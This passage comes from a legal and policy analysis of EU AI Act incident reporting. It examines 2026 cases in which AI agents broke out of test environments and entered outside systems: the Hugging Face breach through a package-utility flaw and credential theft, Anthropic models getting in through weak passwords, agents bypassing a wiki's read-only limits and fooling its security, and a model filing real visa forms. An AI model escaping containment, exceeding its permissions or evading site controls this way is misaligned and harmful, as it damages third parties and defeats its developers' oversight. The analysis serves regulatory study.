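The Commission tries to narrow this difference in its guidelines, which say that the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from all providers of models with systemic risk, including those that use other means to show compliance. Non-signatories also have to report the measures they have taken, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. A company that claimed to have an equivalent of Measure 7.6 would find it hard to explain why it kept a major discovery to itself. But the guidelines are non-binding, and this expectation sets no deadline. The Commission's web page on how to submit documents, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lists separate submissions for incident reports,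 for signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports, and for non-signatories' accounts of how they intend to comply, but none for newly discovered capabilities.

Other documents may have to change, whether or not the company has signed. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. If the company repeats the researchers' tests, its results belong in that file. Providers must also keep up-to-date information available to businesses that build the model into their own systems, so that these businesses have "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. The company can protect trade secrets and would be wise to leave out instructions for an attack. A non-signatory may have to tell its business customers about the model's hacking ability before it has any duty to tell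 the AI Office.

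## How was the harm test applied to the incidents of 2026?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems, or allegedly tried to, without their developers intending it. Four of these episodes became public, and they offer the first evidence of how companies and the Commission apply Article 3(49). The evidence is thin because the Commission has mostly commented at press briefings, where officials talked about their contacts with the companies and not about which of the listed harms had occurred.

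All four episodes took place before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, though the duty to report already applied.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had switched off some of the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

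A legal analysis on Mondaq describes how the models escaped a test environment whose only internet connection was through a utility for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that utility and used it to move through OpenAI's internal research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They had inferred that Hugging Face probably hosted the solutions to the test, so they attacked it with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its servers. Over a weekend they took control of the server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several other internal systems.

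Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had compromised parts of the platform's production infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

The damage appears to have been limited. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, and on 16 July it was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that no customer data was stolen.

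The Commission learned of OpenAI's role early. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it, and The Indian Express reported that officials later said the company had done so before going public. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, so it must have told the Commission within about five days. That would meet even the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, if the notification contained what the Code requires in an initial report.

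It is hard to say which of the harms in Article 3(49) the attack on Hugging Face caused. Nobody was hurt. Even if a platform for sharing AI models counts as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face contained the attack, and there is no sign of irreversible disruption. Serious harm to property is also hard to show, because the servers did not become permanently unusable.

The remaining category is fundamental rights. If the datasets or credentials included personal data, the agents' access was a personal data breach under the GDPR, even without a human attacker. The analysis on Mondaq points out that the GDPR's definition covers accidental events. But a breach alone doesn't show that anyone infringed the GDPR. A better argument might be that OpenAI, through its agents, collected personal data with no legal basis. The public accounts don't make clear whether there was any personal data to collect.

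The incident is easier to treat as reportable under the AI Office's own reading of Article 55(1)(c), which includes serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The models exploited a flaw in OpenAI's own software and moved through its research systems before they reached Hugging Face. The reportable event may therefore have been the breach at OpenAI, in which case the harm to Hugging Face would not need to fit any of the four categories.

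Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The first claim is plausible, though it depends on the rights argument or on the AI Office's reading. The second is easy to believe. If the models had escaped and found the solutions on a public website, OpenAI would have learned just as much about what they could do. But without an intrusion into an outside organisation, the case for a report would have rested entirely on the breach of OpenAI's own systems. If the test environment had held, there would have been no breach, and OpenAI would have had only a test result showing that its models could find and exploit an unknown flaw, which is close to the researchers' discovery in the example.

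OpenAI also found out only because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. A provider can't report an incident it hasn't seen.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had entered an outside organisation's production systems. The models were supposed to be in isolated environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. According to Hardwareluxx, the models got in through weak passwords or access points that required no login, and did not need any newly discovered flaws.

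Anthropic announced this on 30 July. The next day, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them "bilaterally" beforehand. The officials expected more information from the companies and had not yet decided whether to follow up "more formally". Anthropic's contact with the Commission sounds more like a briefing than a complete incident report, although it may have filed a report as well.

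It is uncertain here too whether the harm test was met. The published accounts describe unauthorised access, but no injuries or lasting disruption. If the models read personal data, the fundamental-rights item might apply, though the infringement may not have been on the large scale that the Commission's draft guidance requires.

The AI Office's cybersecurity category fits Anthropic's case less well than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's mistake meant Claude did not have to break out of anything, and the breaches affected other organisations' infrastructure. The Code's list of deadlines fits better, since its examples of a serious cybersecurity breach include cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. Whether logging in with a weak password is "serious" is still a matter of judgement.

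These break-ins took much less skill than what the model in the example did. Programs that try common passwords are nothing new. But Anthropic had the stronger reason to file an incident report, because its models had entered systems that real organisations were using. The definition depends on what happened to other people, and a simple intrusion can affect them more than a sophisticated one in a laboratory.

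### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German wiki for software developers, and by 2026 hardly anyone was using it. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, send each other links and answers, and leave hints for later agents.

Four investigators, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the case in early September. According to a news agency report carried by ABC Color, they counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. Other reports give a figure of about 18,000 messages, perhaps because the counts cover slightly different things.

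The agents were allowed to read the site but not to post on it. They got around that restriction and deceived the site's security systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. In some cases they also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways OpenAI did not intend. Two days later, Regnier told reporters that the Commission had received OpenAI's incident report and was examining it, but he refused to say when it had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats the date as the most important missing fact, because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" and the agents had been active since the spring.

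None of the four harms fits well. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no known breach of fundamental-rights obligations and nothing close to serious harm to property. Harm to property is probably the closest fit, because the agents changed thousands of pages that belonged to someone else. But wikis normally keep old versions of their pages, so the owner could presumably restore them, and few people would have missed a dormant site in the meantime.

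The Code's cybersecurity category again seems more likely to apply. Getting past a website's restrictions to post on it is a breach of a kind, but it would be hard to call it serious. If it did count, OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. Hennis cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they spoke publicly about it. If that is right, an incident report filed in September would have been late.

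Hennis suggests that OpenAI preferred to report more than the law required. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just called publicly for common standards on disclosing such events, so relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. This is reasonable speculation, but the Commission has not named the provision under which OpenAI filed, and the company may have had other reasons.

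The evidence also conflicts on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that it had not. Regnier's remark suggests that it had, since he was probably referring to the wiki and not to the earlier report on Hugging Face. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією*, he was answering a question about the wiki when he said that "in this case" the Commission had received a report. Several other outlets understood him the same way. OpenAI probably did file a report on the wiki, but Euractiv was in direct contact with the Commission, so its account can't simply be ignored.

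### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

OpenAI disputes the more serious part of this. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

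If OpenAI's account is right, Article 3(49) does not apply, because downloading public files harms nobody. If the researchers are right that the agents tried to break in, the answer depends on whether the agents succeeded and what they did next. A failed attempt leads to none of the harms listed in the article. It might be a near miss under the Code, but Commitment 9 does not require signatories to report an event that is only a near miss.

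A successful attack on RubyGems could have been far more serious than the one on the wiki. Developers build other programs with the registry's packages, so someone who can tamper with them may be able to reach many computers at once. Euractiv does not suggest that OpenAI's agents did this. The RubyGems incident could have caused great harm but is not known to have caused any, so it might well have been reportable under the 2021 proposal, which included incidents that "might have led" to harm.

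### Why report the wiki and not RubyGems?

The difference between these two cases may not reflect how OpenAI reads the legal threshold. The table compares them with the Hugging Face break-in.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI accept the main allegation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the agents get past restrictions on someone else's system? | Yes | Yes | Alleged attempt |
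| Is a harm listed in Article 3(49) likely? | Possibly, if they accessed personal data | Probably not | None known |
| Did OpenAI report it to the Commission? | Yes | Probably, though Euractiv disagrees | Not by 18 September |

Neither the wiki incident nor the RubyGems incident appears to meet the Act's threshold, so that threshold doesn't explain the difference. A lower one might. If OpenAI reports every confirmed intrusion, perhaps because it accepts the wide reading of the Code's cybersecurity category, it would report the wiki incident but not the RubyGems one.

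Caution about publicity is another possible explanation, but it does not easily account for RubyGems, which also attracted publicity and still had no report a week later. It does fit the timing of the report on the wiki. The investigators published their findings on the wiki on a Friday, OpenAI confirmed them on Saturday, and the Commission had an incident report by Monday. If OpenAI sent the report that weekend, press coverage probably prompted it more than Article 3(49) did.

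The simplest explanation is that OpenAI accepted one set of facts and disputed the other. If it believed its agents had only downloaded public information, it had no reason to think it had an incident to report. If this explanation is right, we can infer little from the contrast about how OpenAI interprets the law.

If Euractiv is right that OpenAI never reported the wiki, then OpenAI reported only the worst of its three known cases. Euractiv infers from this that the company may interpret "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, which would be consistent with the wording of the Act.

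So the two cases establish neither a legal threshold nor a policy of caution. A company may report something it had no duty to report, either to stay on good terms with a new regulator or because its lawyers are unsure, and it may fail to report something it should have. The Commission's acceptance of a report also proves little, since regulators rarely refuse information that companies weren't required to provide.

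### Does the Act cover models that are still being tested?

A separate objection to treating the Hugging Face break-in as a reportable incident is that OpenAI's models were in an internal test, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the duty to report. He argues that Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market, while the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before its release, which leaves a gap in the Act where the worst surprises are likely.

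An unreleased model took part, as Küsters says, but so did GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe, whose provider must report serious incidents. If it was already on sale when the test began, Article 2(8) does not obviously help OpenAI, because the exclusion covers work done *before* a model is placed on the market. OpenAI could reply that a version without the usual filters isn't the product it sells, or that the unreleased model did most of the damage. Neither reply is very strong, because the filters are part of the safeguards around a model, and Article 3(49) doesn't require a system to be the only cause of harm.

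The objection is much stronger when a test involves only an unreleased model. Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in "real world conditions", but an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing badly. The Act defines it as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to collect reliable data, and OpenAI did not intend to test its models on Hugging Face. Supporters of a wider reading can still point out that a model that attacks another company's servers is operating in the real world.

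The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Recital 97 gives some support to the claim about internal use. It says the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights, which implies that some internal uses do count. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, given how much damage they could do.

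However, a model in an ordinary capability test seems to fall under the Act's exclusion for research and prototyping. The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that a company already uses every day to write its own software than for one it is only testing.

A third argument, which Hardwareluxx attributes to an unnamed Commission official in its summary of a Euronews report, is that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market. This makes practical sense, since research is presumably exempt because it stays in the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. But Article 2(8) exempts activity that takes place before a model's release, and an escape doesn't change the release date.

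Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the Commission's case-by-case approach doesn't provide enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it reads the exemption. He is surely right, because a company whose unreleased model escaped tomorrow would have at most a few days to decide whether to report it, and would have to rely on a comment to a news service.

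Signatories of the Code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are less able to rely on the exemption, because Commitment 9 also covers serious incidents during development. The dispute therefore matters most for companies that have not signed.

### The AI Office's inquiries

The Commission's formal inquiries concern the intrusions more than the reports about them. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) summarises that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify it independently. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

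These were apparently among the safety and security requests the Office sent in late August. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, puts the first use of the powers on 24 August, a few days earlier than other reports do.

Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said on 9 October that one security question is whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

The topics of the requests fit the duties to evaluate models, mitigate risks and maintain cybersecurity better than the duty to report incidents. The AI Office can therefore pursue the companies without deciding whether anything was a serious incident. If a model got out because its test environment was badly built, the provider may have breached Article 55(1)(b) or (d), regardless of what it reported. The testing exemption could still be an obstacle, since it limits those duties too.

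By mid-October, the Commission had not announced any breach or imposed any penalty. It had also not said whether the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were simple requests or formal decisions. The difference matters because the Act lets the Commission fine a company for failing to supply information requested by decision.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can impose and that it can't keep a model off the European market, which seems too pessimistic given this power. He is more persuasive when he says that a restriction might achieve little if the model remains available on the internet.

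In October, Anthropic disclosed another case. A model it was testing was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the US government, but it is unclear whether it also reported it to the AI Office. It probably didn't have to under Article 3(49), since the incomplete forms don't amount to any of the four harms.

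On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such "breakouts", although governments are demanding change. This is broadly true in the EU too. The law limits companies' choice, but so far they have made the first judgement on every case, and no authority has publicly overruled a company's judgement.

### A simulated attack

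The closest real case to the researchers' discovery involves GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models from the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the model had carried out unrequested attacks in 6.3% of fully simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

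This is easier to call an incident or malfunction than the example is, because the model attacked without being told to, which fits the draft guidance's "unexpected system behaviour" quite well. GPT-5.6 Sol was also already on the market, so the exemption for unreleased models does not apply.

The attacks caused no harm outside the simulation. They injured nobody, disrupted no infrastructure, exposed no real person's data and damaged no property, so the finding is not a serious incident under Article 3(49). The cybersecurity category doesn't change this, because the model didn't breach a real system and the simulation was too well isolated for the result to be a near miss in the usual sense.

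In July, the same model had helped to attack a real company, and OpenAI notified the Commission within days. An unrequested attack in a simulation and one on a live platform may come from the same tendency in the model, and a regulator would want to know about both. But incident reporting distinguishes them by whether the test environment contained the attack.

It is not clear whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the British result. As a signatory, it would have to update its Model Report if the result materially undermined its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. OpenAI could argue that the result did not, because after July the company already knew that GPT-5.6 Sol might attack outside systems, and any update after the Hugging Face break-in should have covered that risk. The argument would be weaker if OpenAI had attributed the July attack to the unreleased model or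 to unusual test conditions, because the 6.3% rate would then be new information about a product already available in the EU.

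## Should harmless discoveries be reportable, and how could EU law say so?

The AI Office would surely want to know that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched unrequested attacks in a simulation, whether or not the law requires OpenAI to report it. It would also want to know about the researchers' discovery in the example. But a badly written reporting duty could give the Office more reports than it can handle and give companies a reason to test less.

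### The case for reporting

In the example, the AI Office gets an updated Model Report on 12 October at best, five weeks after the company hears from the researchers. A company that hasn't signed the Code may never send anything. If a criminal discovers the same ability on 20 September, the Office may first learn of it from an attack on a hospital. With early notice, the Office could ask what the company has restricted or start evaluating the model itself.

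Reporting would help other companies too. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a surprising ability in one model is a reason to check the others. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories identifying their models' risks must already take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them. The Office could therefore warn other signatories that a model with ordinary tools can now find unknown flaws, but only if someone had told it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other about such capabilities, but that doesn't help companies outside the agreement.

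Requiring harm also makes reporting depend on luck. Suppose two companies release models with the same hidden ability, which both companies' tests missed. Researchers find it in one model, while criminals find it in the other and use it to cause harm. Only the second company has to file an incident report. That difference makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but much less if the aim is early warning, because both discoveries provide nearly the same information about what models can do.

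Hoefer makes a similar point about near misses, which can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. His argument is slightly weaker for capability discoveries, because a laboratory test may not show how real safeguards hold up against a real threat, as a near miss does.

### Five objections

A duty to report "dangerous capabilities" would need to define the term, since critics can object that nobody agrees on which abilities are dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who fix them, and experts may disagree about whether a new model adds much to existing hacking tools. The duty could use the capability-based risk tiers that the Code already requires companies to set for four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

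The AI Office might also receive far too many reports. People get models to do forbidden things every day, and one provider could send hundreds of notices even if only 5 to 15 providers have to report. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code warned that the Office had few staff, who constantly faced urgent deadlines. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that it was nobody's job to follow frontier AI development. The staff shortage is a reason to keep the threshold high, but also a reason to require reports, since an office that can't follow the frontier itself depends on companies to tell it what they find. The Office now does some of this work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it presented an overview of recent capabilities and incidents to the Act's Advisory Forum in November.

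A third worry is that reports would spread dangerous knowledge. A full account of how the researchers made the model attack business software would be close to a set of instructions. But an early notice could state only what the model did, roughly under what conditions, and what the company has done since. Signatories already give the AI Office far more detail in their Model Reports, normally without redactions, so a short notice would add little risk. Warnings to other companies need more care, but the industry accepts that some sharing is necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors".

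A harder problem is that a company may test less if every alarming result leads to a report. The law limits this, because providers must evaluate their models anyway, and Measure 3.2 of the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Outside researchers may also find what the company avoided finding. But a company could meet all its testing duties and still cancel an extra month of work that would have uncovered its model's most dangerous capability.

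Legal protection for companies that report early would reduce their incentive to stay silent. Hoefer explains that a candid report can reveal what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. Such protection is easier to justify for a harmless discovery than for an incident, because there is no victim whose claim it might weaken. Some incentive to stay silent would remain, since a company may still fear that the AI Office will restrict its model.

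Finally, for signatories, the duty would overlap with the Model Report. A second full report on the same discovery would waste time, but a one-page notice would be worthwhile because it would arrive weeks earlier. Commitment 7 already lets signatories refer in their Model Reports to information they have given the AI Office elsewhere, so they wouldn't have to repeat it. Non-signatories have no Model Report, so the notice wouldn't duplicate one.

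On balance, the case for reporting seems stronger, but only for a short notice about a small class of serious discoveries.

### What recent work proposes

On 18 September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It begins with the summer's break-ins, which the public learned about only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the victims and government evaluators. Kara sees this as a sign of important gaps in the existing rules. Californian officials said that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU law didn't require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to routinely share the lessons with other developers.

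Two of Kara's seven recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A third would pilot "safe harbor" arrangements to make companies more willing to report candidly.

The other four cover what happens around and after an incident. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its source, and rules on what data developers must preserve. It also wants developers to plan fixes, and someone to check that they make those fixes and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

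The seven recommendations are sensible responses to the Hugging Face attack, where investigators had an event to reconstruct. As worded, none of them clearly covers an ability that researchers find in an orderly test. The one on near misses comes closest, but it would help only if "near miss" were defined much more broadly than usual.

Wei and Heim have better terms for the example. They distinguish four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A hazard is a condition of the system itself, and it becomes a situation once the system is exposed to the outside world. In the example, the model's hacking ability was a hazard, and it arguably became a situation when the company released the model in March. By September there had been no near miss or harm event.

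Their study compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and identifies design options for the United States. One of the choices is the stage at which reporting begins. Their framework allows for collecting reports of hazards, though they don't argue that the EU should do so.

Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting systems meant to help people learn from failures and those meant to hold companies responsible for harm. Few systems do both well, because someone who fears a fine is less likely to volunteer information. They suggest that policymakers who want both may need separate systems. The duty in Article 55(1)(c), which is backed by large fines, already has to serve both purposes. This is a reason to give capability discoveries their own reporting channel instead of stretching the definition of a serious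 incident to cover them.

The study also favours collecting information from many sources. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the agency's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The EU could similarly let the researchers in the example report directly to the AI Office. The company would then have less to gain from delay, since the Office would already know what to ask about. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want similar channels for the high-risk rules, where the draft guidance gives outside researchers no structured way to report.

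According to Hoefer, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and thereby compromises its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The agencies also want reports of near misses.

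Even this broad approach would probably leave out the researchers' discovery, because they had asked the model to attack the software. The British simulation fits better, because the model attacked without being asked.

### Testing three possible rules

EU legislators could restore potential harm to the definition of "serious incident", require reports of near misses, or require a notice when a model reaches a risk tier that its provider has defined. The table applies these options to the example and to four other cases.

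| Case | "Might lead to" harm | Near-miss duty | New risk tier reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers discover the hacking ability | Arguable | Probably not | Yes, if a tier describes the ability |
| Staff stop an attack on a hospital just in time | Yes | Yes | Only if the attack reveals a new ability |
| A model makes unrequested attacks in a sealed simulation | Arguable | Probably not | Only if it reveals a new ability or the tiers cover tendencies |
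| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, which the user ignores | Yes | Yes | No |
| A filter blocks a request for help with a cyberattack | Arguable | Arguable | No |

The first option would change Article 3(49) to cover an incident or malfunctioning that "leads or might lead to" one of the listed harms. This would clearly cover the interrupted attack on the hospital, but whether it would cover the example is as uncertain as it was under the 2021 proposal. A company could argue for reporting because other people might copy the researchers' method, or against it because the test was over and had led to nothing.

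This wording would also cover many trivial events, because it sets no minimum probability. Even one wrong answer about a medicine would qualify, since it might lead to a death. EU law on medical devices uses similar words, but an infusion pump has one purpose and fairly few ways to fail, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Legislators could instead write "is reasonably likely to lead", which would exclude most trivial events, but companies would then have to estimate how likely a criminal is to use a newly discovered ability.

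A near-miss duty based on the Code's definition would cover the attack on the hospital and, if the researchers' allegations are right, the attempt on RubyGems. On the better reading of "near miss", it would not cover the discovery in the example, so adopting GovAI's first recommendation wouldn't by itself settle whether new capabilities are reportable. The duty could also produce many reports about ordinary misuse. A provider's filters may stop many requests for help with hacking in a single day, and some of those requests could have ended in a serious incident. The rule would need a limit, such as covering only attempts that got past at least one safeguard and reached a real target.

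The third option, aimed at capabilities, might read: "Providers shall notify the AI Office within five business days of having reasonable grounds to believe that a model on the market has reached a systemic risk tier that their latest report treats as not reached."

Suppose the company has three tiers for cyber offence. A model in the lowest tier can exploit known flaws, one in the middle tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software, and one in the top tier can break into well-defended infrastructure without human help. The Model Report of 2 September placed the model in the lowest tier, but the researchers' evidence suggests that it belongs in the middle one. If that evidence is credible when it arrives on 7 September, the company has to notify the AI Office by 14 September, four weeks before the earliest date for the updated Model Report. The wrong medical advice and the blocked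 request wouldn't count, because neither shows that the model has reached a new tier.

The weakness is that companies write their own tiers. If this company had no middle tier, the discovery would fall between the other two and the company would not have to give notice. A careful company with many tiers would also report more often than a careless one with few, which might make the careful company look worse, and companies could start spacing their tiers more widely to avoid this. The AI Office receives each signatory's Framework, which describes the tiers, so it could object in advance if it noticed the problem.

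Tiers also leave gaps. Measure 4.1 of the Code lets companies include a model's tendencies in their tiers but doesn't require it, so a model that attacks without being asked might stay in the same tier. For risks other than the four the Code specifies, companies may use other criteria instead if tiers aren't suitable. A company that hasn't signed the Code may have no tiers, in which case the law would have to require it to set some.

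A common minimum would fix most of this. The law could require companies to report specified abilities, such as the automated vulnerability discovery already mentioned in the Code's description of cyber risk, even if their own tiers don't include them. Experts would have to update the list regularly, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. The list would still be easier to apply than a "might lead to" harm standard, because companies can test what a model does more easily than they can predict how others will use it.

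### Four ways to change the rules

The Commission could issue guidance on its own, and the AI Office could start a revision of the Code. A new duty in the Act, or a new definition of "serious incident", would need approval from the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission can itself update some parts of the Act, such as the computing threshold for systemic risk, but not Article 55 or the definition.

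| Instrument | What it could do | Who would have to follow it | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidance on Article 55(1)(c) | Explain the existing duty and invite voluntary notices | Nobody, though the Commission would apply it | Months |
| Revised Code | Add a promise to send capability notices by a deadline | Companies that sign the revised version | About a year |
| Separate notification duty in the Act | Make capability notices compulsory | All providers of models with systemic risk | One to three years |
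| Amended Article 3(49) | Treat potential harm as enough for a serious incident | Those providers and, through Article 73, providers of high-risk systems | One to three years |

These times are rough estimates based on experience. The experts took about nine months to draft the Code. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, but the Omnibus came into force only eight months after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Guidance can be slow too, and by late November 2026 the guidance on Article 73 had been in draft for 14 months.

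The Commission can't use guidance to change the definition in Article 3(49), which Parliament and the Council adopted. It has already come close to this limit, or perhaps exceeded it, by reading Article 55(1)(c) to include serious cybersecurity breaches. If it also included harmless discoveries and fined a company for not reporting one, the company could ask the Court of Justice to apply the definition as written, and would probably win.

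Within those limits, the Commission could still add a form for voluntary capability notices to its website and explain what a short notice should contain. It could also promise not to treat an early notice as an admission that the provider had tested its model badly. That promise would have some legal weight, since in *Dansk Rørindustri* the Court held that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules about how it will act.

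Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, is a better basis for encouraging early notices than a stretched reading of "serious incident". But it is too general to support a fine for a late notice.

The Code can't override the definition either, because its Glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. The Act's definition would prevail over any revision that called a harmless discovery a "serious incident". The drafters could instead use another name, such as "capability notice", and put the promise to report in Commitment 7, next to the rules on updating Model Reports. The promise would then fall under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which applies even if no harm has occurred.

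Revising the Code would be the quickest way to set a firm deadline, but the deadline would apply only to companies that accept the revised Code. A new reporting commitment would also strengthen Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act, and current signatories might object to it.

A separate duty would be much better than an amendment to Article 3(49). The amendment would also change Article 73, so makers of recruitment software and medical AI would have to report potential harm even though the problem is with general-purpose models. With a separate duty, legislators could choose a threshold and a deadline that suit capability discoveries, and set lower fines for honest mistakes. The new duty would also give model providers a counterpart to the Article 20 duty to report risks.

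### Has the Commission announced any of this?

As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any of the four changes. The closest thing to new guidance is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October. It interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and offers a detailed checklist. A similar study of Commitment 9 could clarify what "near miss" and "serious cybersecurity breach" mean, but none seems to exist yet.

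Revising the Code is the option with the clearest timetable. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period began with publication. The Office may also propose updates in response to new technology, changing risks or experience with the rules, and the incidents of 2026 would probably qualify on all three grounds. The drafting experts had asked for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases, but the Commission has said only that the Office may propose a "streamlined process". The signatories already meet the Office in a taskforce, where they could discuss a change. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a session on 17 July 2026 about how to implement particular measures.

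Outside pressure has mostly been for stricter enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the existing rules fully and build the capacity to check companies' claims about their models. By his account, their main demands didn't include a new definition of a serious incident.

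For now, the Commission can get information about capabilities by asking for it. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider complies with Article 55. According to Uuk, the Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic cover both the break-ins and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A model that is harder to monitor hasn't necessarily harmed anyone, so the Commission evidently wants to know about some dangers before they lead to an incident. But it could ask about this danger only because the reports had already reached it.
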